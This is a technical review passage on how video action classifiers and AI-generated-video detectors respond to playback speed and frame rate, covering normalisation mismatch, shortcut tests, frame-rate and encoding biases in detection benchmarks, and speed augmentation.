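The gap at 4 frames depends heavily on the dataset. It was 21.86 points on Something-Something V2, but 2.15 on Kinetics-400 and 2.58 on HMDB51. This fits the normalisation account if Kinetics-400 and HMDB51 features respond mostly to static content, because their statistics would then change little when the frames are further apart. Fixed statistics do not always reduce performance. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) describes a detector that rescales its features with statistics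 collected at 8 frames per second, and its performance was essentially unchanged at rates from 2 to 24.

The explanation is less convincing for transformers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation, which transformers commonly use, has the same problem. But layer normalisation calculates its mean and variance from the current input, so it has no stored values to become outdated. Its learned γ and β could still suit one frame count better than another. Uniformer, which combines convolution with attention, also loses accuracy at an unfamiliar frame count. It scored 22.38% at 4 frames after training at 16, while a model trained at 4 scored 44.33%.

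### What the remedy shows about the cause

FFN trains one network on 4-, 8- and 16-frame versions of each video. All three versions use the same convolutions and final classifier, but each has its own normalisation layers, with separate μ, σ², γ and β. Each version also has small convolution layers that adjust the shared weights.

Only the 16-frame prediction is trained on the true label. The other two learn by distillation, meaning that they learn to imitate the 16-frame prediction. If p₄, p₈ and p₁₆ are the predicted probabilities, the loss is

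L = CE(label, p₁₆) + KL(p₁₆ ‖ p₈) + KL(p₁₆ ‖ p₄)

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the KL terms measure how far the other predictions are from the 16-frame one. At test time, FFN uses the normalisation and extra layers for the nearest frame count it was trained on.

With Uniformer on Something-Something V1, FFN scored 51.41%, 56.64% and 58.88% at 4, 8 and 16 frames, which is 7.08, 5.15 and 2.17 points higher than Uniformers trained separately at each frame count. These gains do not measure how much mismatched normalisation lowers accuracy, because each separately trained model has normalisation statistics fitted to its own frame count. In the TSM results, FFN's advantage over separate training almost disappears without distillation, so the improvement probably comes mainly from learning to imitate the 16-frame predictions.

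The run with shared normalisation is more useful for judging the cause. Sharing the normalisation layers lowered TSM's accuracy by 7.06 points at 4 frames, 1.40 at 8 and 6.17 at 16. The loss may be smallest at 8 frames because statistics pooled over all three frame counts suit the middle count best. The network with shared normalisation was still 15.19 points more accurate at 4 frames than the ordinary 16-frame model.

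The experiment doesn't establish that normalisation explains about 7 of the 22 points that FFN recovers at 4 frames. The shared normalisation layers had also processed 4-frame clips during training, so their statistics were no longer those of a 16-frame model, and some of the other 15 points could come from better statistics. Separate normalisation also gives each frame count its own γ and β, so some of the 7 points could come from this extra flexibility.

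Another run casts doubt on how general the shared features are, because the network adapted to two speeds without becoming invariant to the speeds between them. An FFN trained only at 4 and 16 frames scored 41.69% and 49.79% at those counts. At 8 frames, it used the layers fitted to 4 and scored 37.93%, barely above the ordinary TSM. At 10 frames, it used the layers fitted to 16 and scored 46.11%.

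These experiments show that normalisation matters, but its share of the original 19.11-point gap remains unknown. To measure it, the team would have needed to change only the normalisation statistics of the 16-frame model.

### Tests that would isolate speed

To run the missing experiment, a researcher would only need to freeze every learned weight in the 16-frame model, run unlabelled 4-frame clips through it, and replace μ and σ² with the values from those clips. *NOTE* (2022) describes this replacement as a common way to adapt networks to changed images. *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition* (2022) takes a related approach, adapting a video model until its feature statistics on damaged clips match those from training. Neither paper isolates the effect of normalisation at an unfamiliar speed.

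If refitting the means and variances did not restore accuracy, outdated values could not be the main problem. But a recovery would not rule out reliance on speed. Suppose a model labels a clip "running" whenever a motion feature is well above average. Doubling the speed of every test clip raises that feature, and refitting μ brings it back to normal, which fixes the errors even though the model still uses speed.

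To investigate why accuracy falls, a researcher could take each error that appears when the speed changes and compare the usual apparent speed of the predicted class with that of the true class. If the model uses speed, errors should move towards faster classes at 2× and towards slower ones at 0.5×. Missing a key moment would not explain that reversal. The test needs no retraining, but it does need the wrong labels, and both Zhang and colleagues and Ganesh and colleagues reported accuracies without them. A positive result would show that the model uses speed, but not that speed is a shortcut, since some labels do depend on tempo.

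Holding the covered time fixed is harder than it sounds. If L frames cover C seconds of the event, the frames are C/L seconds apart, and something moving at v pixels per second shifts by

d = v·C/L

With both C and L fixed, the apparent speed can change only if the movement itself changes. Zhang and colleagues fixed C and changed L, which removes the coverage problem but changes the number of poses the network receives. In some models it also disturbs the position embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each frame's place in the sequence. In *StretchySnake*, Siddiqui, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had to stretch or shrink these embeddings to run a video model at other frame counts, and they found that models still lose accuracy at clip lengths they were not trained on.

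Showing the same pictures in a different order can change the speed without changing the content. For example, eight frames, A to H, can make two 16-frame clips, one that plays A to H twice and another that shows each frame twice before moving on (AABBCC and so on). Both contain the same pictures equally often and cover the same part of the event, but the first moves at roughly twice the average pace. The comparison isn't perfect, because the first clip jumps back halfway through and the second stutters. The skeleton experiments by Malzard and colleagues come closest to this test, since MS-G3D received shortened clips on a loop and recovered most of its accuracy when interpolation restored the pace.

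Researchers could also pair the content of one class with the speed of another, for example by slowing a clip of running until the movement between frames matches jogging. They could then count how often the model chooses the label that fits the content, the label that fits the speed, or an unrelated one. Image researchers have long run similar cue-conflict tests on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that this method often fails to separate the two cues cleanly. Changing playback speed leaves each frame intact, but it still changes how much of the action the clip covers, and the motion blur may no longer match the new speed.

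The closest existing video test, in *SemanticMoments* (2026), uses 250 sets of three synthetic videos: a reference, one with the same motion but a different appearance, and one with the same appearance but different motion. The test separates motion from appearance, but it does not pair one class's content with another class's speed.

Any of these tests should first confirm that the frames the model receives show faster motion, because sampling frames evenly across a clip can cancel the speed change. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) includes such a check for pairs of retimed clips. In every example audited, the average difference between neighbouring frames rose for "faster" and fell for "slower".

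### What explanation masks can establish

An explanation mask marks the parts of an input that support a prediction. In principle, a mask over time could show whether a classifier needs motion. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) fits two masks to each clip without changing the classifier. The spatial mask keeps some pixels sharp and blurs the rest. The temporal mask keeps some of the eight frames and replaces each of the others with a copy of the nearest kept frame. The procedure searches for small masks that preserve the original prediction.

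The temporal masks find frames that affect the classifier's prediction. On EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset of first-person kitchen videos, the team froze frames in order of their importance in the mask and tracked a TSM classifier's confidence in the verb. Confidence averaged 0.21 over the freezing process, compared with 0.50 for masks from an adapted older method. On Something-Something V2, however, the kept frames alone preserved TSM's prediction in only 13% of clips.

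A temporal mask cannot show that a model uses speed, because speed depends on the interval between frames. If the mask keeps two frames of a runner, the classifier may rely on the pose in each, their order, or the distance the runner has moved. Freezing a frame removes all three at once.

The masks may be better at finding predictions that do not need speed. For "wash", the temporal mask kept an average of 0.8 of a frame out of eight, while the classifier stayed about 90% confident. Speed cannot support a prediction on a clip frozen in this way, but the classifier might still use both static and moving cues on the original clip. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026) similarly warns that a model that does no better with a whole video than with its last frame may still be using temporal information. Vasu and colleagues therefore treat "wash" as a possible static shortcut that should be tested by intervention.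 One way to test it would be to play those clips at several speeds.

The two masks are also not fully separate. During fitting, the training signal meant for one mask affected the other about as strongly as that mask's own signal did. For Something-Something V2, whose labels do not split into a verb and a noun, the procedure also pushes the temporal mask towards frames with more visible movement. The temporal mask then partly reflects where movement occurs, whether or not the classifier uses that movement.

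### Synthetic videos and a deliberate speed shortcut

Researchers can control which cues appear together in synthetic videos. *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (2021) argues for using such videos for this reason and introduces PathTracker, in which a model must follow one dot among identical ones. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) uses simple moving objects to test whether models can tell the direction of motion.

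The most tightly controlled video set for speed comes from *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026). Its 3,000 videos show a white ball on a grey background, with speed, acceleration and direction almost uncorrelated. Controlling these matters because a probe that predicts speed from a network's features might only be combining features that each detect the ball at a particular position.

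The ball's starting points are spread so widely, including outside the picture, that its possible positions cover the screen evenly in every frame. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position therefore has the same average activation in every frame, whatever the speed. If a feature's average activation rises and falls with speed, the feature must use more than the current frame. The test found such features in VideoMAE, V-JEPA2 and TimeSformer, but it can't establish that they represent speed specifically. It also doesn't show that the models rely on them to assign labels, and erasing them gave mixed results on Something-Something V2 compared with erasing static features.

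The Temporal Shape dataset has labels, which a shortcut experiment also needs. In *Recur, Attend or Convolve?*, Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues (2021) generated 20-frame clips in which a dot or a handwritten digit traces a circle, line, arc, spiral or rectangle. The object's appearance is unrelated to the label, and its speed varies within each class. They used the clips to test whether networks still recognised the shapes when the moving object or the background changed.

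A small change to the generator would let the same task test directly for a speed shortcut. One network would train on mostly slow circles and fast lines, and another on clips where speed and shape are unrelated. Both would then classify slow and fast examples of every shape. If only the first network misclassified fast circles as lines, the cause would be the link between speed and shape in its training clips, because the architecture and test clips would be the same. The slow clips would need to show the whole path, since an unfinished circle is an arc.

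Broomé and colleagues did not link speed to shape in this way. Repeating the experiment with speed linked to shape in 60%, 75% and 90% of the clips would also show how strong the correlation must be before a network starts to rely more on speed than on shape.

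## Frame rate and motion as giveaways in detecting AI-generated video

A detector of AI-generated video labels each clip as real or generated. Timing can easily become a shortcut because the real and generated clips come from different sources. Dataset builders usually take the real clips from one or two existing collections, and most of these clips were filmed at about 30 frames per second. The generated clips come from a range of models, each of which tends to produce a fixed number of frames at a fixed rate.

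The number of generators can make a dataset look more varied than it is. AIGVDBench, which Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, has more than 440,000 videos and covers 31 generators. But the part that Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) audited in *Where the Real Clips Came From* draws all its real clips from one collection. They sampled up to 500 clips per source from four benchmarks and recorded the typical frame rates and lengths:

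| Benchmark | Frame rate, real | Frame rate, generated | Median length, real | Median length, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenVidBench | 30 fps | 10 fps | 250 frames | 16 frames |
| AIGVDBench | 30 fps | 24 fps | 158 frames | 33 frames |
| DVF | 30 fps | 8 fps | 484 frames | 36 frames |
| GenVideo plus Kinetics-400 | 3 or 30 fps | 8 fps | 89 frames | 29 frames |

The 3 fps clips come from MSR-VTT, a collection of YouTube videos. The originals run at 25 to 30 fps, but GenVideo distributes them at 3 fps.

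None of GenVidBench's eight generators typically produces 30 fps video, so a rule that calls every 30 fps clip real would classify almost every clip correctly. Most detectors don't read the frame rate from the file, but it still affects how much changes between the frames they process. If real and generated scenes moved equally fast, the generated ones would have a higher apparent speed because their frame rates are lower. But generated scenes often contain less movement, which lowers their apparent speed. Frame rate and amount of motion are therefore separate cues that can partly cancel out.

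### What an AUC measures

Most results in this field are AUCs, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each clip a score, and a threshold turns the scores into labels. A lower threshold catches more generated clips but also flags more real ones. The curve plots the share of generated clips caught against the share of real clips wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated clip scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half:

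AUC = P(s_gen > s_real) + ½·P(s_gen = s_real)

Suppose two generated clips score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real clips score 0.6 and 0.2. The generated clip scores higher in three of the four possible generated-real pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score real clips higher than generated ones. Even with a high AUC, a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another.

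### Repeated frames in ReStraV

The clearest case of a frame-rate shortcut involves ReStraV, a detector that Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025) proposed in *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*. They reported an AUC of 0.986 on a dataset called VidProM. ReStraV takes 24 frames from two seconds of video and uses an image network to turn each frame into a list of features, z. It treats these as points along a path and measures how long the steps are and how sharply the path bends. If Δᵢ is the step from point i to the next, the bend between two steps is

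θᵢ = arccos(Δᵢ·Δᵢ₊₁ / (|Δᵢ||Δᵢ₊₁|))

The idea is that real footage traces a straighter path than generated footage.

Taking 24 different frames from two seconds of video requires at least 12 fps. An 8 fps clip has only 16 frames in two seconds, so at least 8 of the 24 inputs must be repeats. A repeated frame gives a step of zero length and an undefined bend. Michels, Jorissen and Michiels (2026) discovered these repeats and described them in *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection*. Cakiroglu and colleagues report that Michels et al. also found that a single feature detecting the repeats comes close to ReStraV's accuracy.

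Cakiroglu and colleagues then removed the difference in frame rate by converting every GenVidBench clip to 8 fps with the same video encoder, encoder settings and picture size. They fitted a linear classifier to ReStraV's features and tested it on generators absent from its training data. On the same clips, the AUC fell from 0.852 before conversion to 0.601 after. Four of the five generators in this comparison originally ran at 8 to 10 fps, so only generated clips contained repeated frames before conversion, whereas all the clips contained them afterwards.

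For comparison, ReStraV's features separated GenVidBench's two collections of real videos from each other with an AUC of 0.587. The remaining AUC of 0.601 is hardly better than this real-versus-real score.

The conversion changed the compression and picture size as well as the frame rate, but a second test points to frame rate as the cause. The team trained the classifier on unconverted AIGVDBench clips, set its threshold to flag 5% of the benchmark's real clips, and then processed those real clips in stages. Re-encoding them at their original frame rate left the share flagged at 5%. Resampling them to 8 fps raised it to 72%, and resizing them afterward didn't change it.

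ReStraV's features may still contain some evidence of generation. On AIGVDBench, the same conversion raised the AUC from 0.672 to 0.783, possibly because frame rate had been interfering with detection. Before conversion, the classifier scored between 0.78 and 0.94 on the three generators that run at 10 or 16 fps, but only 0.48 and 0.23 on the two that run at 24 fps. Five generators are too few to establish whether frame rate was the cause, and they differ in much more than frame rate.

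### Changing the frame rate of one label

ReStraV's drop came from making the frame rates of real and generated clips alike. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies did the opposite, starting with similar frame rates and introducing a difference. They used 1,000 real clips and 520 clips from ten commercial generators. They reduced the real clips to lower frame rates, then repeated frames so that every file still ran at 24 fps.

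They tested two detectors that need no training on generated videos. The first, from *D3* (Zheng, Suo and colleagues, 2025), measures how far the features move from one frame to the next and how much that distance varies. Clips with more variation score as more real. The second, STALL, from Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues' *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods*, scores how typical the frames and the changes between them are of real video.

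Both detectors take 8 frames per second, or every third frame of a 24 fps file. The second column below numbers the frames of the reduced clip and lists which ones the detectors receive:

| Frame rate of real clips | First six frames received | D3 AUC | STALL AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 fps | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| 12 fps | 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 0.900 | 0.852 |
| 8 fps | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
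| 6 fps | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0.977 | 0.830 |
| 3 fps | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| 3 fps, generated clips too | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.785 | 0.914 |

At 3 fps, the real clips freeze and then jump. D3 uses that variation as a cue for real footage, so its AUC rises to nearly 1 even though it is no better at recognising generated video. This gain disappears when the generated clips have the same stutter.

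As the frame rate falls, D3's score rises at 12 fps, returns to its starting point at 8, and rises again at 6. An 8 fps clip fits the detector's sampling exactly and produces even steps, whereas a 12 fps clip produces steps of alternating length. The amount of motion barely changes between 24 and 12 fps (the average distance between frames goes from 8.78 to 8.58), but D3's measure of variation rises from 3.44 to 4.07. D3 is therefore responding to uneven timing here.

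This matters for published scores because GenVideo's real clips come from the 3 fps version of MSR-VTT. TokenRhythm reports that D3's AUC was at least 0.989 for each of the ten generators with those clips, but ranged from 0.813 to 0.872 with the 24 fps real clips.

### Detectors tested at several frame rates

As mentioned earlier, STALL performed about equally well from 2 to 24 fps in Ben Hayun and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is a step in the method that removes the size of each change. If x is the list of features for a frame, STALL scores

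(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) / |xₜ₊₁ − xₜ|

This keeps the direction of the change but gives every change a length of 1. A wider gap between frames usually makes the change larger, and STALL discards that difference in size.

STALL's AUC nevertheless fell by 0.051 in the TokenRhythm test when only the real clips dropped to 3 fps. Nearly all of the loss came from its temporal score. STALL skips exact repeats, but re-encoding can leave tiny differences between repeated frames, and dividing each difference by its length turns it into a full-sized change in an arbitrary direction. These changes would make real clips look unusual, which may explain the loss, but the team did not test this by removing the repeats and scoring the clips again.

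If the frame rate changes in the same way for real and generated videos, it can't reveal which is which, so any drop in performance shows how much the detector needs closely spaced frames. Changing the frame rate for only one group shows whether the detector reacts to a difference in frame rate between the two. A detector can do well on the first test and still use frame rate as a shortcut.

Other detectors are more sensitive to the frame rate itself. Umar, Sahar and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Advection Deficit*, measure how much of the change between two frames ordinary movement can explain. They convert the frames into compact representations, estimate how each part of the picture has moved, and shift the first representation to match. Their score is the share of the change left over:

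R = |zₜ₊₁ − W(zₜ)|² / |zₜ₊₁ − zₜ|²

Here z is the representation of a frame and W shifts it along the estimated movement. If movement explains the whole change, R is 0.

This score gave an AUC of 0.792 on 967 clips, but only 0.598 at 10 fps. When frames are further apart, movement is harder to estimate and more of the scene appears or disappears between them, so real clips also have a large unexplained remainder. The AUC was also lower for clips with little motion (0.701) than for those with a lot (0.895). In a nearly still clip, the total change is small, so minor errors can dominate the ratio.

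Umar and colleagues and the STALL team used different clips, so differences in method may not account for the whole contrast. But dividing by the total change, which removes its overall scale, did not make the Latent Advection Deficit independent of frame rate.

### The amount of motion

Michels and colleagues examined four motion-based detectors and found that biases in preprocessing and frame sampling accounted for a substantial part of their reported performance. They also found that generated clips in the evaluation datasets generally moved less from frame to frame than real ones. On a dataset without that difference, the performance of all four detectors fell nearly to chance.

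Performance also dropped severely when the team rebalanced the datasets or applied simple spatial changes to the clips. The rebalancing result is more direct evidence of a motion shortcut, because spatial changes can alter both appearance and motion. Enlarging the picture by 50%, for example, also increases every displacement by 50%.

A detector based on frequency patterns in the picture performed strongly on all the datasets, which makes it less likely that the rebalanced clips were impossible to classify.

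The motion difference does not appear in every benchmark. Cakiroglu and colleagues measured average motion after limiting all clips to the same number of frames. As the only signal for telling real from generated clips, this measure had an AUC of 0.48 on GenVidBench and 0.49 on AIGVDBench, no better than guessing. When they selected real and generated clips with matching amounts of motion, no detector's AUC changed by more than 0.016.

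The two findings may be partly compatible on GenVidBench, where this measurement kept each clip's original frame rate. The generated clips mostly have longer gaps between frames, so similar movement per frame could mean slower movement per second. But the AIGVDBench clips all ran at 8 fps, and the difference was absent there too. Relying on the amount of motion can therefore inflate a detector's score on one benchmark and have little effect on another.

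### Differences between real collections

Real video collections can differ in properties of movement other than average motion. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared six collections using motion vectors, which video encoders store to save space. For each small block of a frame, a motion vector records the offset to a similar block in another frame. They summarised these vectors with 13 statistics, covering the amount of motion and how it changes over time, and trained a classifier to tell one real collection from another.

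Four collections of 30 fps YouTube videos were hard to distinguish from one another, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.64. But the classifier could separate AIGVDBench's real clips and the 3 fps MSR-VTT clips from every other collection, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.98. All the clips were converted to 8 fps in the same way. Converting the MSR-VTT clips repeats frames, which probably helps the classifier identify them. AIGVDBench's real clips were originally 30 fps, so their original frame rate cannot explain why they differ from the YouTube collections.

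When GenVideo and Kinetics-400 were combined, motion vectors distinguished the two real collections from each other (0.976) better than they distinguished real clips from generated ones (0.806). A detector trained on a single real collection could therefore learn to recognise that collection and mistake other real footage for generated video.

A classifier was trained on ReStraV's features from AIGVDBench, with a threshold that flagged 5% of that dataset's real clips as generated. At the same threshold, it flagged 9% to 12% of the clips in four other collections of real video, and 90% of those in MSR-VTT. Choosing a new threshold using real clips from the target collection brings the share of real clips flagged back to about 5%, but the detector then misses more generated video. In tests between GenVidBench and AIGVDBench, the share of generated clips caught with ReStraV's features fell from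 39% to 22%.

### Encoding traces

A video file also carries traces of its compression. Encoders store some frames as complete pictures and others as changes from neighbouring frames. Using only the number of frames of each type, Cakiroglu and colleagues separated real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.999 on GenVidBench. Most of this separation came from clip length. When they gave all clips the same encoding settings and limited the number of frames, the AUC fell to 0.48 on GenVidBench but stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on the other three benchmarks. Even with identical settings, the encoder chooses frame types according to the content. Fixing the pattern of frame types and dropping the shortest clips brought the AUC to exactly 0.5 on all four benchmarks.

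Most detectors receive decoded pictures, so they cannot use these counts directly, but compression can still affect their results. WaveRep, which looks for traces of generation in the pixels, wrongly flagged 24% to 27% of the real clips in DVF, which are in the older MPEG-4 format. Re-encoding them in the more common H.264 format, without changing the frame rate, reduced this to 6% or less. ReStraV, by contrast, did not react to re-encoding but reacted strongly to frame rate. In TokenRhythm's tests of D3 and STALL, changing the H.264 quality setting moved the AUC by less than 0.002.

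Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors of generated images learn from differences in JPEG compression and image size. In *Real Data Lies*, Fang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a related bias in video, where real and generated clips differ in quality. Matching frame rates would not fix either problem.

Standardising the files may not remove the timing cue. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) describes its dataset of 140,000 clips, which have uniform frame rate, resolution and bitrate, as free of shortcuts. Uniform settings remove an obvious giveaway, but two files can run at 24 fps while one shows every frame eight times. A check for repeated frames would detect this.

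### What carries over to action classifiers

An action classifier could learn the same kind of shortcut, but these results don't show that existing ones have. Each source in a detection benchmark supplies only real or only generated videos, whereas an action dataset more often has clips of many actions from the same platform, which weakens the link between label and frame rate. ReStraV and D3 also reduce a video to a few measurements of how its frames change, so they have little else to use, while an action classifier can often rely on the scene.

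Rizwan, Khan and Kamran (2026), in *Is It PTSD or the Production?*, studied 634 public interview videos from 13 sources, 11 of which contained either only people who had disclosed post-traumatic stress disorder or only people who had not. Frame rate, resolution, duration and bitrate together predicted the label with an AUC of 0.986. The visual models processed every video at 10 fps, but those that used faces still scored between 0.93 and 0.96. A model that received only the background, with the person removed, scored 0.945, so the scenery predicted the label nearly as well as the file properties did.

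For an action dataset, a sensible first check is to try predicting the action from each file's frame rate and duration alone. If these don't predict the action, the recorded frame rate is unlikely to be a shortcut, though the check would miss slow motion saved in an ordinary 30 fps file, where the header gives only the nominal frame rate. If they do, lowering the frame rate for one action at a time would show whether the video classifier's predictions follow the frame rate, much as D3's scores did.

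## Training on altered playback speeds

Speed augmentation, one remedy for classifiers that fail at unfamiliar playback speeds, resamples training clips to other speeds and keeps their labels. If fast and slow versions of a jump have the same label, speed is less useful for predicting that label.

### The resampling procedure

Ganesh and colleagues trained the classifiers from their speed tests again with a procedure they call T-RECS. It works as follows:

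1. Take a run of N frames from a training video.
2. Draw a speed factor α.
3. For each input position i from 1 to L, take frame ⌊αi⌋ of the run, where L is the number of frames the network accepts.
4. Train on those L frames with the video's original label.

The program draws a new α each time it loads a video, so the network trains on the same jump at many speeds. This needs no extra footage and little extra computation. For C3D, N is 50 and L is 16, so even at α = 3 the last index is 48, which is still within the run. Low values of α cause more trouble. At α = 0.2, the 16 inputs span only 0.13 seconds of 30 fps footage. Hardly any action is recognisable from its movement in that time, yet the clip keeps its label.

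The distribution of the speed factor α matters as well as its range. Ganesh and colleagues drew α uniformly between 0.2 and 3.0, which makes 71% of the clips faster than normal. About 36% run at 2× or more, but only 11% run at half speed or less. Doubling and halving are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so drawing α uniformly on that scale between 1/3 and 3 would put 18.5% of clips at 2× or more and the same share at half speed or less.

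Their second schedule cycles through the factors with a sine wave. The printed formula is

α = 0.2 + 2.8 sin(vₙ)

where vₙ is the number of videos processed so far. A sine runs from −1 to 1, so this α would run from −2.6 to 3.0 and be negative about 48% of the time, which would point to frames before the start of the clip. The training code must have done something else, because the paper describes factors that cluster at 0.2–0.4 and 2.8–3.0. The formula 1.6 + 1.4 sin(vₙ) would fit that description. It stays between 0.2 and 3.0 and puts about 17% of draws in each of those two bands, compared with 7% each for uniform draws.

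### One speed per clip, or several

Multiplying playback speed by a single factor changes the whole clip equally, but many actions speed up or slow down partway through, as when a diver stands still on the board and then falls. *Random Temporal Skipping for Multirate Video Analysis* (Zhu and Newsam, 2018) therefore draws a separate random gap between each pair of neighbouring input frames.

Drawing each gap between sampled frames independently makes the motion uneven but varies the overall speed of the clip little. Suppose a program draws 15 gaps this way, each between 1 and 5 frames. The average gap in a clip then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 1.41 if the program draws one gap and uses it throughout. Independent gaps should help with unsteady movement and lost frames. A single gap per clip is the better choice if one class may have more slow-motion footage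 than another.

*SMV-EAR* (Fan and Hao, 2026) varies the speed within recordings from event cameras, which record the time of each brightness change at each pixel instead of taking frames. The method picks a few separate intervals in a recording and stretches or squeezes the timestamps in each with a randomly chosen function, such as a power or a cosine. Since timestamps can take any value, it does not have to drop or create frames. The functions never change the order of events, so sitting down cannot turn into standing up. On HARDVS, a dataset of 300 actions, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 67.56% of recordings with augmentation and 63.56% without it.

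Changing the playback speed of ordinary video can leave pauses, double images or mismatched blur. A network could learn to recognise these artefacts and treat altered clips separately, which would defeat part of the purpose of the augmentation. Gao and colleagues found that blur matters for a related task, estimating a video's physical frame rate. They compared their model with one trained on plain frame dropping and concluded that adding realistic shutter effects to the training clips was critical.

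Some pipelines vary the sampling stride for other reasons. *A Multigrid Method for Efficiently Training Video Models* (2019) changes the stride, clip length and picture size during training to save computation, and reaches similar accuracy. *SC3-Eval* (2026), which evaluates robot controllers with generated video, trains its video model at either 10 or 20 fps, chosen at random for each small batch of clips. The paper calls this a form of data augmentation because the model receives no direct information about the frame rate.

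### The retrained classifiers

The table gives the accuracy of Ganesh and colleagues' models at normal speed, followed in brackets by the spread over the same 15 test speeds as before.

| Model and dataset | Trained at normal speed | Random factors | Sinusoidal factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, HMDB51 | 60.92% (3.55) | 64.18% (1.84) | 65.42% (2.32) |
| I3D, UCF101 | 88.95% (6.00) | 91.09% (2.21) | 91.83% (1.92) |
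| C3D, HMDB51 | 49.41% (3.11) | 49.74% (1.45) | 49.54% (1.26) |
| C3D, UCF101 | 78.35% (2.67) | 79.20% (1.18) | 79.83% (1.34) |
| TSN, HMDB51 | 44.12% (0.79) | 44.38% (1.47) | 43.79% (0.94) |
| TSN, UCF101 | 77.40% (1.02) | 78.14% (1.05) | 79.22% (0.96) |
| ConvNet+LSTM, HMDB51 | 45.36% (0.64) | 47.39% (0.61) | 47.19% (0.68) |
| ConvNet+LSTM, UCF101 | 78.91% (0.62) | 76.82% (0.45) | 78.48% (0.59) |

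I3D and C3D, the two 3D convolutional networks, became much steadier on both datasets, with their spread falling by between 35% and 68%. I3D also became more accurate at normal speed, which is surprising because training on other speeds could easily have lowered its accuracy there. C3D's accuracy on HMDB51 hardly changed. After training with random speed factors, it classified five more of the 1,530 test clips correctly, while I3D classified 50 more.

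Results are mixed for TSN and ConvNet+LSTM, which were already steady. Training with random speed factors nearly doubled TSN's spread on HMDB51, though it remained small, and lowered ConvNet+LSTM's score on UCF101 by about two points.

The test speeds all lie within the range of the training speeds, so the experiment shows that I3D and C3D can learn to handle speeds they were trained on. It doesn't show whether they learned a general tolerance for speed that might extend to 5× footage.

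Ganesh and colleagues also trained models with one fixed factor, which can increase the spread. I3D trained at 0.4 had a spread of 8.65 on HMDB51 and 9.29 on UCF101, the largest in the experiment. A fixed factor of 1.5 reduced the spread to 2.77 and 3.29.

Part of the reason is that the fixed factor also applied at test time, on top of the speed under test. When the 0.4 model was tested on 0.2× footage, its input ran at 0.08×, with each original frame shown about twelve times in a row. The 2.5 model received the same footage at 0.5×. Ganesh and colleagues call this a rate-cancelling effect. Models with factors of 1.5 and 2.5 did better than those with 0.4 and 0.8 on the slowest footage, and the order reversed on the fastest. A fixed factor therefore shifts the range of speeds a model handles well, whereas random factors widen it.

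### Gains that may have little to do with speed

Zhu and Newsam's experiment on UCF101 gives further evidence that varied training speeds help. They altered the test videos by skipping frames and compared networks trained with and without random skipping:

| Test videos | Without random skipping | With random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Fixed sampling, 1 frame apart | 93.4% | 95.8% |
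| Fixed sampling, 3 frames apart | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Fixed sampling, 5 frames apart | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| Random sampling, up to 5 frames apart | 87.0% | 92.3% |

Random skipping cut the loss on randomly sampled videos from 8.6 points to 4.1. Among the classes, diving gained the most (7.2 points), followed by hammer throw, shot put and golf swing. Playing the flute gained nothing, and drumming lost half a point. This order makes sense because a flute is just as visible at any speed.

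The sizes of the class gains are harder to trust. Zhu and Newsam say that they come from the last row of the table, where the overall gain is 5.3 points. But only ten classes gained 3.4 points or more, and even if every unlisted class had gained 3.4, the average would be only about 3.3. Weighting by class size cannot explain the difference, because UCF101's classes are similar in size. The class figures may come from another row.

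Better accuracy on ordinary footage is much weaker evidence about speed, because almost any reasonable distortion of the training clips can help a network when labels are scarce. In *Learning Representational Invariances for Data-Efficient Action Recognition*, Zou, Choi and colleagues (2021) tested several distortions on UCF101 with labels for only 20% of the training videos. Their network first predicts a label for each unlabelled clip from a lightly altered version. If its confidence reaches 95%, training pushes its prediction for a heavily altered version towards the same label.

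Plain speeding up and slowing down gave 41.66% accuracy. Randomly replacing frames with the previous frame gave 43.14%. Reversing the clip gave 43.40%, and overwriting its second half with a copy of the first gave 42.77%. Training on the labelled clips alone gave 38.91%, although the gap between this and the other results also reflects the benefit of the unlabelled videos.

Reversal and copying leave the pace of movement unchanged, apart from the jump where the copied half begins, yet both did better than changing the speed. Randomly replacing frames mainly adds stutter and barely changes a clip's average speed, because each replacement frame comes from only one position earlier, though Zou and colleagues describe it as a way to learn speed invariance. These results suggest that much of the gain from temporal augmentation comes from variety in general.

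*Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026) trains a network without labels on fast and slow views of the same video. Accuracy was 80.0% with both kinds of view, 78.6% with fast views only and 77.5% with slow views only. The paper attributes the improvement to features that respond to motion, but a wider mix of training views could also explain it.

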